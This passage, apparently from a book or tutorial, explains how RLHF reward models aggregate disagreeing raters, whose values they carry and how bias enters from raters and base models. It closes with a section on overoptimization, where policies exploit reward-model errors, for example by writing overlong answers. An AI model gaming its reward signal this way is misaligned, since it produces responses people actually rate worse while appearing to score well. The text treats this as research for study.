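The X and Y example also assumes that raters always choose the response they prefer. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) instead gives each rater a personal Bradley–Terry model, so that a weak preference produces nearly random choices. If the difference in a rater's utility between X and Y equals the difference in that model's scores, the 80% choose X only 52.5% of the time, while the 20% choose Y more than 99% of the time. X then wins 42% of comparisons, and the fitted reward model scores Y higher. Inconsistent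 choices can therefore help, because they show that a preference is weak.

Asking raters how strongly they prefer a response is more direct, but it doesn't guarantee that strong preferences will count enough. Under the scaled loss, which counts a "much better" label three times, the minority in the first version of the example would have a weight of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 against the majority's 0.8, so X would still win. Regression on marks would recover the average utility if raters all marked their utility on a common scale.

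### An incentive to misreport

A rater who knows how the scores combine can gain by lying. In the example with A, B and C, the 60% who like A best could claim to prefer C to B. B's average win rate would fall from 0.7 to 0.4, C's would rise to 0.5, and A would come first with 0.6. Only a third of this group would need to lie for B to tie with A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues take this weakness from existing theory of the Borda count and don't test whether raters exploit it. Contractors who judge unrelated prompts have little reason to do so, and they would need to guess what others will choose. The incentive is stronger for an organised group that gives feedback on a product and cares about one subject.

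### When all scores share the same weights

The Borda theorem lets each response have a score of its own, whereas a real reward model computes every score from one set of weights. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the effect of this restriction in a linear model, where the features are fixed and training adjusts only their weights. They use two axioms, or minimum standards, from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions:

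- **Pareto optimality** requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response scores higher.
- **Pairwise majority consistency** requires that if the majority's choices form a ranking that some set of weights can produce, the scores follow that ranking.

With unrestricted scores, the Bradley–Terry fit meets the unanimity standard but can fail the majority standard, as it did with A, B and C. Ge and colleagues prove that the linear fit can fail both. This holds for any loss in a broad class of convex functions, so replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with another common one doesn't help.

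Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, use a single-rater case to explain how a fitted reward model can contradict a unanimous preference. In a numerical version, the rater values one unit of a first feature at 0.5 and one unit of a second feature at 1. Response P has features (1, 0), Q has (0, 0) and R has (−0.1, 0.1). They are worth 0.5, 0 and 0.05 to the rater, who therefore slightly prefers R to Q. Suppose the model's two weights can be any numbers whose squares add up to 1. The loss is lowest with weights of about 1.00 and 0.06, which give R a score of −0.09, below Q's 0.

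The fitted model puts Q and R in the wrong order because P differs greatly from both of them in the first feature. Putting weight on that feature makes the model more confident about the two comparisons that involve P, which lowers the loss more than ordering Q and R correctly would. With several raters, the weights don't need to be limited in advance. When raters disagree about a pair, a wide score gap raises the loss whichever response scores higher, and enough such disagreements limit the weights in a similar way.

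Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and for scores from a network with one hidden layer, a fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded weights. For polynomials, the proof constructs a set of responses for the chosen degree, with eight responses for degree two and 112 for degree ten. It therefore doesn't show how often a large reward model makes this mistake on real preference data. Large groups of raters are also rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy consider unanimity more relevant when a developer judges responses by a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and treats each principle as a voter.

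Researchers have proposed several repairs for linear models, each with limitations. Ge and colleagues build the ranking from the top down. For each place, they consider the responses that a linear score can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and choose the one that beats the most others by majority vote. Their method respects both unanimous preferences and consistent majorities, but it assumes that a linear score can also represent each rater's own ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the data. If the differences between compared responses have equal length and point evenly in all directions, then under some further assumptions the fitted model respects unanimous preferences. It can still contradict a consistent majority, and real text is unlikely to produce such even data.

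In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) make no assumptions about the raters or the choice of pairs. They point out that a linear score cannot produce some rankings. For example, if three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, no weight can put the middle one first. Their method adds a separate correction to each response's score and looks for the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. New responses have no correction, so only the linear part is usable in practice. A second version also penalizes the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On the Machine Deliberation dataset, which records each rater's labels separately, this version reduced violations of the two axioms by 16% compared with an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit.

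### Predicting a distribution of scores

Instead of settling a disagreement, a reward model can report it. In distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduce, the network predicts a range of scores for each response. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the predicted probability that a beats b is

Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version divides the probability among ten evenly spaced scores. A wide distribution is meant to show that the response's value depends on something the network can't see. It is not a sign of too few labels, and it should remain however many the developer collects.

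A developer can use the distribution to avoid contested responses. Suppose one response has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and another has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Ranking by the mean puts the first response higher, but ranking by the 1% quantile, the value that scores fall below only 1% of the time, puts the second higher, because its quantile is about −0.7 and the first's is about −3.7.

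Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, with the objective (helpful or harmless) as the hidden context. In the original data, a network could infer the objective from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The team therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons under the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the original rater, it agreed with that rater 63% of the time.

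They then fine-tuned reward models from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. In each pair, one response was safe and the other gave the harmful help. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful response higher, and how often it scored the response labeled more helpful higher on ordinary helpfulness prompts.

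| Reward model | Labels | Harmful response scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by 1% quantile | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels, ranked by mean | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
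| Ten levels, ranked by 1% quantile | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the best case, ranking by the low quantile roughly halved the single-score model's failures but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points. Failures fell from 47 pairs to 25 with the ten-level version and to 38 with the mean-and-variance version. The experiment scored existing responses and didn't train a policy against the quantile, so it can't show whether a policy trained that way would learn to produce harmful responses that the model wrongly treats as uncontested.

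The team also used the predicted distributions to detect that the data mixed two objectives, by measuring the share of variation in scores that the visible text accounts for. In the mean-and-variance version, this share was 0.89 for helpful labels alone, 0.77 for harmless labels alone and 0.53 for both together. In the ten-level version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the labels clearly lowered the share in both versions, but a value of 0.53 came from mixed labels in one and from harmless labels alone in the other. A developer without a comparison dataset could not tell from that figure alone whether important context was missing.

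Predicting a distribution doesn't remove the limits on what we can learn from labels. The two populations that split evenly over X and Y produce the same labels, so the model would predict the same distributions for both. Choosing the low quantile also gives people who dislike a response something close to a veto, which is a decision about whose preferences count. A near-veto suits dangerous instructions better than information about the Pell Grant, which most customers in the hypothetical case would mark down.

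### Models of groups, individuals and juries

If a dataset records who gave each label, a developer can make the rater part of the reward model's input. In the example, one model would learn the ranking A, B, C and another would learn B, C, A, so neither would have to combine conflicting rankings. Halpern and colleagues describe several such designs. Some sort raters into groups, by demographic category or past choices, and fit a reward model to each group. Another, which Halpern and others proposed in 2025, fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed shares, without sorting the raters first.

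Training a separate reward model for each person would take far more labels than one person gives. Methods that model individual preferences therefore assume that people differ in only a few ways. They might learn a handful of shared reward components, such as brevity and warmth, and use a few comparisons from each person to estimate how much weight that person gives each component.

If raters split evenly between two responses, one label from each rater can't show whether everyone is indifferent or half firmly prefer each response. If the developer asks everyone the same question again, indifferent raters will repeat their first answer about half the time, while those with firm preferences will always repeat it. Halpern and colleagues report theoretical results in which, under certain conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the full distribution of preferences. Asking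 raters to choose the best of three responses, instead of the better of two, can have a similar benefit.

If everyone gets the same system, the developer still needs a rule for combining the separate predictions. In a jury of modelled raters, the developer chooses a panel, predicts each member's verdict on a response and applies a voting rule. By majority vote, a panel with six members from the first group and four from the second would choose A, and a panel with the numbers reversed would choose B. The main advantage is that the developer can see and defend the panel's composition and voting rule, which in ordinary training depend on how the dataset happened to be collected. The developer can also see how many members would object.

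The drawback is that the verdicts are predictions, and they are likely to be least reliable for people who gave few labels. A jury whose models learned only from choices has the same difficulty with strength of preference, because a rater who always picks Y over X produces the same labels whether they prefer it by 0.1 or 5.

Halpern and colleagues outline these designs but give no results showing which works best. If the system can identify the user, it can skip the vote and give the answers that user's own model ranks highest, but they note in their survey that this may reinforce people's existing views and narrow the information people see.

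### How bad can the loss be?

Gölz and colleagues use distortion to measure how much utility is lost by learning from comparisons. Distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the trained policy achieves, in the worst case over all populations. Utilities run from 0 to 1. A rater chooses a over b with probability σ(k · (u(a) − u(b))), where a larger k means more reliable choices. With k = 5, a rater picks a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 99% of the time, but picks a response with utility 0.6 over one with utility 0.5 only 62% of the time.

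If each rater supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

For k = 5, the bound is about 2.5, so any method will achieve at most about 40% of the possible average utility in some population. The bound rises with k because more reliable choices carry less information about how strongly people feel.

With no limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point, standard RLHF has a distortion of at most a constant times k². When k is large, the distortion is also at least about k, which is roughly twice the unavoidable minimum. If the policy's KL divergence from its starting point is limited, the distortion can grow exponentially in k. It has no upper bound for a given k if the developer draws the two responses in a pair in a correlated way.

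An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, stays at the minimum in all these settings when k is large. It learns to predict the outcome of each comparison directly rather than giving each response a single score. It then looks for a policy whose responses raters would prefer to any other policy's at least half the time. In the example, it would always give A, which wins both of its comparisons. If raters instead chose A over B, B over C and C over A, each by 70 to 30, it would give each response a third of the time.

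These guarantees are for the worst possible population, with a single prompt and unlimited comparisons. They don't show that Nash learning serves real users better on average. Nash learning also can't recover information missing from the labels. In the 80–20 example, if raters always choose what they prefer, it gives X every time, as would a policy trained on the Bradley–Terry scores without a penalty.

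### Different values or different readings of the task?

These remedies all treat disagreement as a difference in what people want, but Ghafouri and colleagues object that raters may instead be answering different questions. When asked which response is more helpful, one rater may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for steps to take. They could want the same things from a chatbot and still choose differently because they interpret "helpful" differently. A model of each rater would then reproduce differences caused by unclear instructions as if they were differences in values. As the repeated ratings in PRISM suggested, some labels may not reflect any settled preference.

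A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, so repeating the questions won't reveal that raters interpret the criteria differently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria, or testing whether particular questions work differently for different groups. They argue from research on surveys that raters may differ in this way, but they don't measure how much of the disagreement in preference data it explains.

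Some indirect evidence suggests that the share isn't trivial. Researchers in the Reddit summarization project resolved most of their disagreements by discussing the pairs. The discussions may have cleared up different readings of the task, but they may also have drawn attention to details someone had missed or led people to defer to a confident colleague.

The HH-RLHF experiment fits this objection well, since its hidden context was the instruction, not anyone's values. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves note that raters may apply different, unrecorded objectives because they interpret the instructions differently. If the developer knows the instruction, adding it to the reward model's input would remove that source of disagreement without the model having to predict a distribution. Clearer instructions would help less with the college applicants, because they can all understand the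 Pell Grant question the same way and still need different answers.

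## Whose values does a reward model carry?

A reward model's scores depend on who its raters were, because training averages over their choices, and on what the developer told them to look for. They also depend on the base model, because preference labels leave many questions unanswered and pretraining on a huge amount of text has already biased the network towards some answers.

### Who the raters were

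OpenAI published the results of a voluntary, anonymous survey of the roughly 40 contractors who rated responses for InstructGPT. Nineteen of them answered. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of those who answered, and Americans 17%. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The prompts the contractors worked on were about 96% English and came mostly from OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, the company chose those customers from a waitlist, and the first people on it were OpenAI employees.

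Anthropic used a different pool of raters in the same year. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their training data, describes the raters on the project that produced the HH-RLHF comparisons. All of them lived in the United States, and 68% were White. About 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree. The raters for both 2022 assistants were therefore mostly young and well educated, but the two groups came largely from different countries.

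Later disclosures from Anthropic are more general. The company says of Claude 3, and similarly of Claude 4, that it works with several data work platforms, which hire and manage the people who choose between outputs. Some datasets still come with a profile of their raters. *HPSv3* (2025), which covers preferences between images, reports that 56% of its raters were women and 89% were between 18 and 40. The paper presents their youth as an advantage because young raters know current fashion trends. That may be true for advertising pictures, but a model trained on these labels has little evidence about what older people like.

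PRISM, the dataset that supplied the question about the South African president, links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), its 1,500 English-speaking participants come from many countries and include two samples that match the census populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. Researchers can use the profiles to check whose preferences a reward model predicts well, which they can't do when a dataset records only the choice.

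### Screening and instructions

OpenAI kept only candidate raters who did well on a four-part test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, such as toxic or political passages, and ranked responses, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement with OpenAI's researchers. They also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of seven, with a cutoff of about six. Finally, they said for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech, a question OpenAI added because it could not legally choose contractors by demographic background.

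A test like this selects for sharing the researchers' taste as well as for being careful. Suppose that in 70 of its 100 pairs one response is plainly better, and the other 30 depend on taste, such as whether a blunt answer beats a gentle one. A careful candidate whose taste differs from the researchers' might match them on 68 of the 70 and 2 of the 30, which is 70% overall. A careless candidate who shares their taste might match them on 50 of the 70 and 28 of the 30, which is 78%. With a cutoff of 75%, only the careless candidate passes. The reward model then imitates a pool of raters in which the researchers' taste is more common than it was among the applicants. Testing the model on held-out labels from the same pool can't reveal this skew.

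Anthropic's 2022 project picked the most prolific workers and, as *Decoding Alignment* notes, did not filter them by agreement with the researchers. This avoids selecting for the researchers' taste but may favour people who work quickly.

Developers pass on their priorities more directly through the instructions they give raters. When InstructGPT's raters labelled the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A rater who followed both sets of instructions could label the same pair of responses in opposite ways, and the reward model learned only from the labels given under the first set.

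OpenAI also told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. For example, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could predict this accurately. OpenAI acknowledged that it was aligning the system partly to its own researchers' preferences, since they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

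PRISM's organisers took the opposite approach and gave participants no guidelines on what makes a response good. The labels therefore reflect the participants' own standards. But this makes it harder to avoid the problem Ghafouri and colleagues raised, that people may simply read the question differently.

### Do groups of raters choose differently?

The make-up of the rater pool wouldn't matter if every group of people made the same choices, and there is some evidence that they do. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgements of which of two actions was preferable in various scenarios, where only one of the actions showed a particular trait. People chose that action at a consistent rate across all the age, gender and nationality groups the study recorded.

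Most of these people lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of the world. Groups with equal averages can also disagree about individual scenarios. Suppose younger people choose the assertive action at work and the patient one at home, while older people do the reverse. If half the scenarios are set at work and half at home, both groups choose the assertive action half the time but disagree about every scenario.

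InstructGPT's reward models were only about three percentage points less accurate at predicting the preferences of raters they had not been trained on. This suggests that the raters largely shared a standard, though they all came from one pool. Raters are more likely to differ on contested subjects than on whether a summary is clear. Opinion surveys are better for finding such differences, and they also let researchers compare a reward model with groups of people who never rated anything for it.

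### Reward models and public opinion

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with American survey respondents. The survey data covered 493 questions on subjects such as science, politics and personal relationships, and divided people into 60 groups by features such as age, income and party. Elle had each model score every possible answer to a question, and turned the scores into shares:

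share of answer c = e^(r(c)) / (sum of e^(r) over all the answers)

The next step was to measure how closely these shares matched those of a group of respondents. For answers with a natural order, such as from "very good" to "very bad", the measure was

match = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of possible answers. W is the average number of steps along the scale that the model's shares would have to move to reproduce the group's. If a model's shares for four answers are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and a group's are the reverse, W is 1.0 and the match is 0.67. Elle averaged the match over all the questions.

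The overall match depended mostly on the model. In a separate comparison with PRISM's participants, which used a different distance measure, the match with the whole sample ranged from 0.73 for the model Beaver to 0.93 for Pythia 7B. The order of the groups, ranked by how well a model matched their survey answers, was much more stable. The rank correlation between models averaged 0.67, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation was highest for income groups (0.91), political parties (0.83) and age groups (0.80), but only 0.42 for education, 0.30 for ethnicity and close to zero for citizenship. The models' scores came closest to the views of people from the American South with less formal education.

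These results do not show that the raters held these views. The survey respondents had not labelled data for these models, and the study did not compare the models with the raters who had. For at least one of the seven models, Starling, the preference labels came from an AI system. Three others came from a single project, OpenAssistant. The reward models were also built on base models trained on large collections of text, which could tilt them all the same way regardless of who the raters were. If anything, one would expect a different result from rater pools like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, in which most people had degrees.

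The measure may also account for part of the shared order. A model with no opinions would give all four answers a share of 25%. It would match a divided group, with shares of 30%, 20%, 20% and 30%, at 0.97, but a group that mostly agrees, with shares of 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%, at only 0.63. So any model that gives the answers similar scores will appear closer to divided groups. This fits Elle's finding that groups with more extreme political views were among the worst matched, since their members probably agree with one another more. The measure could also explain part of the difference in overall match, because doubling all of a model's scores changes the shares without changing which answer it scores highest.

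Elle found no common pattern of stereotyping across the seven reward models. One test had the models score three endings to a sentence about a person: a stereotype, its opposite and something unrelated. For every group tested, UltraRM most often gave the stereotype the highest score, while several other models showed no clear leaning. If all seven had learned the same prejudices from a common source, their results should have been more alike.

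Telling a reward model whose views to use may not correct a tilt. Elle tried three ways of doing this: a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, and a survey question with the answer already filled in. The effects were small, and most models matched the target group better without any such addition. The models of individual raters that Halpern and colleagues describe could still work, because they learn from labels that record who gave them. But Elle's results suggest that prompting can't easily make up for training without that information. Elle ran all seven models in 2024, and newer ones might respond differently.

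### The same answer for a different person

A user's identity can affect the score even when the response stays the same. Demir, Shen and colleagues tested this on the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026). They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a white or a black person, or a man or a woman. The test covered 1,737 pairs where the difference should not matter, such as requests for cooking instructions.

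A small language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The team kept those with no words for race or gender and had the reward model score each one under both versions of its prompt. The table shows how often the score was higher under the white or male version, and by how much on average. The last two columns separate the responses by the prompt the language model had answered.

| Difference in the prompt | Higher under white or male version | Average difference | Responses to white or male prompts | Responses to black or female prompts |
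|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 69.0% | 0.243 | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Gender | 73.8% | 0.236 | 0.379 | 0.088 |

Demir and colleagues divide each difference into two parts. Let c be a general advantage for the white or male prompt, and let b be a bonus that a response gets under the prompt it was written for. For race,

c + b = 0.331 and c − b = 0.153, so c = 0.242 and b = 0.089

For gender, c is 0.234 and b is 0.146.

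The general advantage, c, is larger and looks worse, but it matters less for training. The level of the scores is arbitrary from one prompt to the next, so c need not reflect any rater's choice. It also cancels out when a training method compares only responses to the same prompt, as this study's method does.

The bonus doesn't cancel out when the reward model compares two responses to the same prompt. If one response was written for the white prompt and the other for the black prompt, the gap between their scores changes by 2b when the prompt changes. That change is 0.18 for race and 0.29 for gender. If the reward model predicts an even split between the two responses for one version of the prompt, then for the other version it predicts about 54% to 46% in the case of race and 57% to 43% in the case of gender. Training therefore rewards the policy for giving people of different races or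 genders different answers to the same question.

This result covers one reward model and doesn't show where the bonus comes from. Both people and language models labelled the Skywork training data, so the source could be the raters, the labelling models or the base model. In image generation, *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that widely used reward models score matched images differently depending on the race or gender of the person shown. It also found that optimizing pictures of Black people to score higher on two of these models led a classifier to label more than 80% of the pictures as White.

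### What the base model contributes

Researchers can isolate the base model's influence by training several reward models on identical labels, each from a different base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, after an odd result in their earlier work. They had given reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary as an answer. A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama favored variations of "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

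The new study began with ten leading reward models from the RewardBench rankings, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. The team wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They measured values with a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two kinds. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern a person's own goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships with others.

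On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words of agency higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words of communion higher. The pattern reversed on questions about the worst thing, so it is unlikely that each family just gives certain words high scores whatever the question. The effect was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

Words related to communion outnumbered words related to agency in both families' top ten answers, but by more in the Gemma-based models. In a search of all the tokens the two families share, the Gemma-based models' top ten contained on average 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models' top ten contained 3.7 and 2.3.

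A second list, of words for five moral concepts, gave less consistent results. When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed in the same direction, so they may not reflect value judgements.

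### Tracing the difference to pretraining

Christian and colleagues then looked at the language models that the reward models were built on. They compared the probabilities that a small Llama model and a small Gemma model assigned to each word as an answer. They found the same split in both the instruction-tuned versions and the earlier versions that had only been pretrained, so at least part of the difference existed before instruction tuning.

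To see how large it was among all the differences between the two families, they reversed the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Given the probabilities of two models, the reversed formula gives the reward that would turn one into the other:

r(x, y) = β · log( π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x) ) + a constant for each prompt

Here π₁ is Gemma and π₂ is Llama. On its own, the formula gives extreme scores to nonsense. If a meaningless token has a probability of one in a trillion in Gemma and one in a billion in Llama, the logarithm is 6.9, although both models would almost never produce it. The team therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. A word with a probability of 5% in Gemma and 60% in Llama then scores 0.81, and the nonsense token scores almost zero.

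"Freedom" had the highest score among more than 85,000 shared tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. The team repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap generally widened as the models got larger.

### How much preference data removes it?

For the controlled test, the team used the Bradley–Terry loss to train reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with the same labels and settings for both. Some runs used a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, and others used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. In the 77,000-pair runs, the team saved each model and ranked the words again after every 1,000 training steps.

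The gap between the two models was widest at the first of these checkpoints. It narrowed over the next few, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. The models moved towards each other, with the Gemma-based model raising its scores for words such as "choice" and lowering them for words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its score for "families" and lowered it for "decision". The labels therefore influenced these scores, but 77,000 pairs were not enough to remove the initial difference between the models.

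The choice of dataset made little difference, but the number of labels mattered. With about 100,000 pairs, the gap between Llama and Gemma mostly disappeared. Many developers use far more. Skywork-V2's training data had 26 million pairs, so this particular difference might not survive in such a model.

Two further results make it harder to treat 100,000 pairs as a general threshold. A reward model that the team built from Alibaba's Qwen family favoured communion even more than Gemma's did. Its gap from the other two did not close at the largest amount of data, and seemed to widen in the 77,000-pair run. The team also examined reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, and the Llama and Gemma versions still differed strikingly. However, that group had added a term to the loss that preserves the base model's ability to write text. Christian and colleagues think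 this term may also have preserved the base model's values, but they did not test it separately.

Their own training method, low-rank adaptation, may have had a similar effect. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, so it could leave more of the base model intact than training the whole network would. The study also relied on one-word answers to very broad questions. The team cites earlier work that found the same qualitative pattern in longer answers, but they measured only scores and did not train a policy to see whether it would talk more about freedom or love.

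### A copy with a starting point

Nobody yet knows how these leanings pass from the base model into the scores. One simple possibility is that both reward models learn to reward the same feature, but the two base models give that feature different values for the same word. Suppose the feature is high for text that sounds like a good answer, and training gives it a weight of 2 in both models. In Llama, the feature is 0.9 for "Freedom" and 0.6 for "Love", and in Gemma the values are reversed. The Llama-based model then scores "Freedom" 0.6 higher than "Love", and the Gemma-based model scores "Love" 0.6 higher. Both could still fit the training labels equally well if no rater had compared the two words.

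Read as predictions, these scores mean that 65% of raters would choose "Freedom" according to one model and 35% according to the other. At least one prediction must be wrong by 15 points or more. Like an excessive preference for long summaries, this is a prediction error, and enough comparisons on the subject should reduce it. But a developer will notice it only if the test set covers the subject. All ten models in the study ranked among the top 40 on RewardBench, and their scores there did not reveal this difference. Christian and colleagues did not ask the raters the question, so it is unknown whether "Freedom" or "Love" is closer to what the raters would have said.

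The leaning can reach a policy through the KL penalty as well as through the scores, because developers often build the policy and the reward model from the same model family, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Suppose the starting model is twice as likely to answer "Freedom" as "Love", and the reward model scores "Freedom" 0.6 higher. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.5, the ideal policy multiplies the odds by e^(0.6/0.5) = 3.3, so it answers "Freedom" more than six times as often as "Love". A reward model from another family could favor "Love" instead.

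A reward model is still a copy of its raters on the kinds of comparison they made often, under the instructions they had. Training moves its scores towards their choices on those comparisons, whatever the base model was. On questions that the labels barely cover, the score is an extrapolation, and its direction depends heavily on the base model. Questions of value may often be among these, since most requests to an assistant are for practical help. Only about 1% of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward model training data were requests for a moral judgement.

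## What happens when a system is optimized against a reward model?

When a developer optimizes a policy against a reward model, the reward model's scores rise faster than the ratings people would give the same responses. If the optimization goes far enough, those ratings can fall. The cause is prediction error, the difference between the reward model's score and the rating a person would give. Optimizing for high scores favors responses that raters would like, but also responses that the reward model overrates.

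### Keeping the highest score

Suppose a response's score is its value to raters, X, plus an unrelated error, Z. X and Z are each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer draws 100 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Suppose a response's true worth and the reward model's error are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the score is their sum. Their variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the best of 100 scores averages about 3.5. The response with that score is worth only about 1.8 on average. If the reward model made no errors, the chosen response would be worth about 2.5, the average maximum of 100 standard normal draws.

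A response can reach the top by being good or by having a lucky error, and the winner has usually had some of both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the exact split for normal distributions. When X and Z both average zero, it is

expected X, given a score of s = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

When the value and the error have equal variances, half of the score is value. If the error had four times the variance of the value, only a fifth of the score would be value, and the highest-scoring of 100 responses would score 5.6 but be worth 1.1.

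Under this formula, a higher score always means a higher expected value. Errors shrink the gain from selection, but drawing more responses never makes the result worse. Drawing more could make it worse only if the errors behaved differently than the formula assumes.

The reward model's errors may be heavy-tailed, which means that huge errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the reward model is exact except that one response in 1,000 triggers a flaw. The flaw adds a bonus unrelated to the response's value, and the bonuses are so large and varied that the response with the largest one always scores highest. The flaw rarely appears in a small sample, but it almost always appears in a sample of 10,000, and the highest-scoring response is then no better than one picked at random.

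| Responses drawn | Best score, normal errors | Value of that response | Value of the winner, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

Even then, the winner is only as bad as an average response. To do worse than average, the policy has to reach responses that the reward model overrates and that raters actively dislike. This can happen when optimization produces responses unlike any in the training data. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. Suppose every 100 words adds 1 to an answer's value up to 300 words, and every 100 words after that subtracts 1. If no answer in the training data is longer than 300 words, the reward model can learn the first rule perfectly and still give a 900-word answer a score of 9 when it is worth −3. Held-out labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because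 they too come from answers of up to 300 words. Gao and colleagues report that optimized policies in other experiments did write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

### The overoptimization curves

Finding where the value peaks requires judging many responses at many stages of optimization, which is expensive with human raters. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing the raters with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

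They measured optimization by the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n selection this is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 100 responses gives a divergence of 3.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and choosing from 1,000 gives 5.9. The curves are functions of d, the square root of this divergence. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of n responses lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, so selection with normal errors would give a nearly straight line in d.

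The proxy scores rose roughly in a straight line, but the gold scores rose to a peak and then fell. Two formulas fit the gold scores well. Each has two coefficients, a and b, which depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score at distance d | d · (a − b · d) | d · (a − b · log d) |
| Distance at the peak | a / 2b | e^(a/b − 1) |
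| Gain at the peak | a² / 4b | b · e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | a / b | e^(a/b) |

The coefficient a sets how steeply the gold score rises at first, and b sets how soon it bends down. For best-of-n, a policy loses its whole gain at twice the peak's distance, or four times the peak's KL divergence. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25. That distance corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. Halving b would double both the peak's distance and its gain.

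The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for n up to 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it at n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less satisfactory near the start of optimization, because its slope there is infinite.

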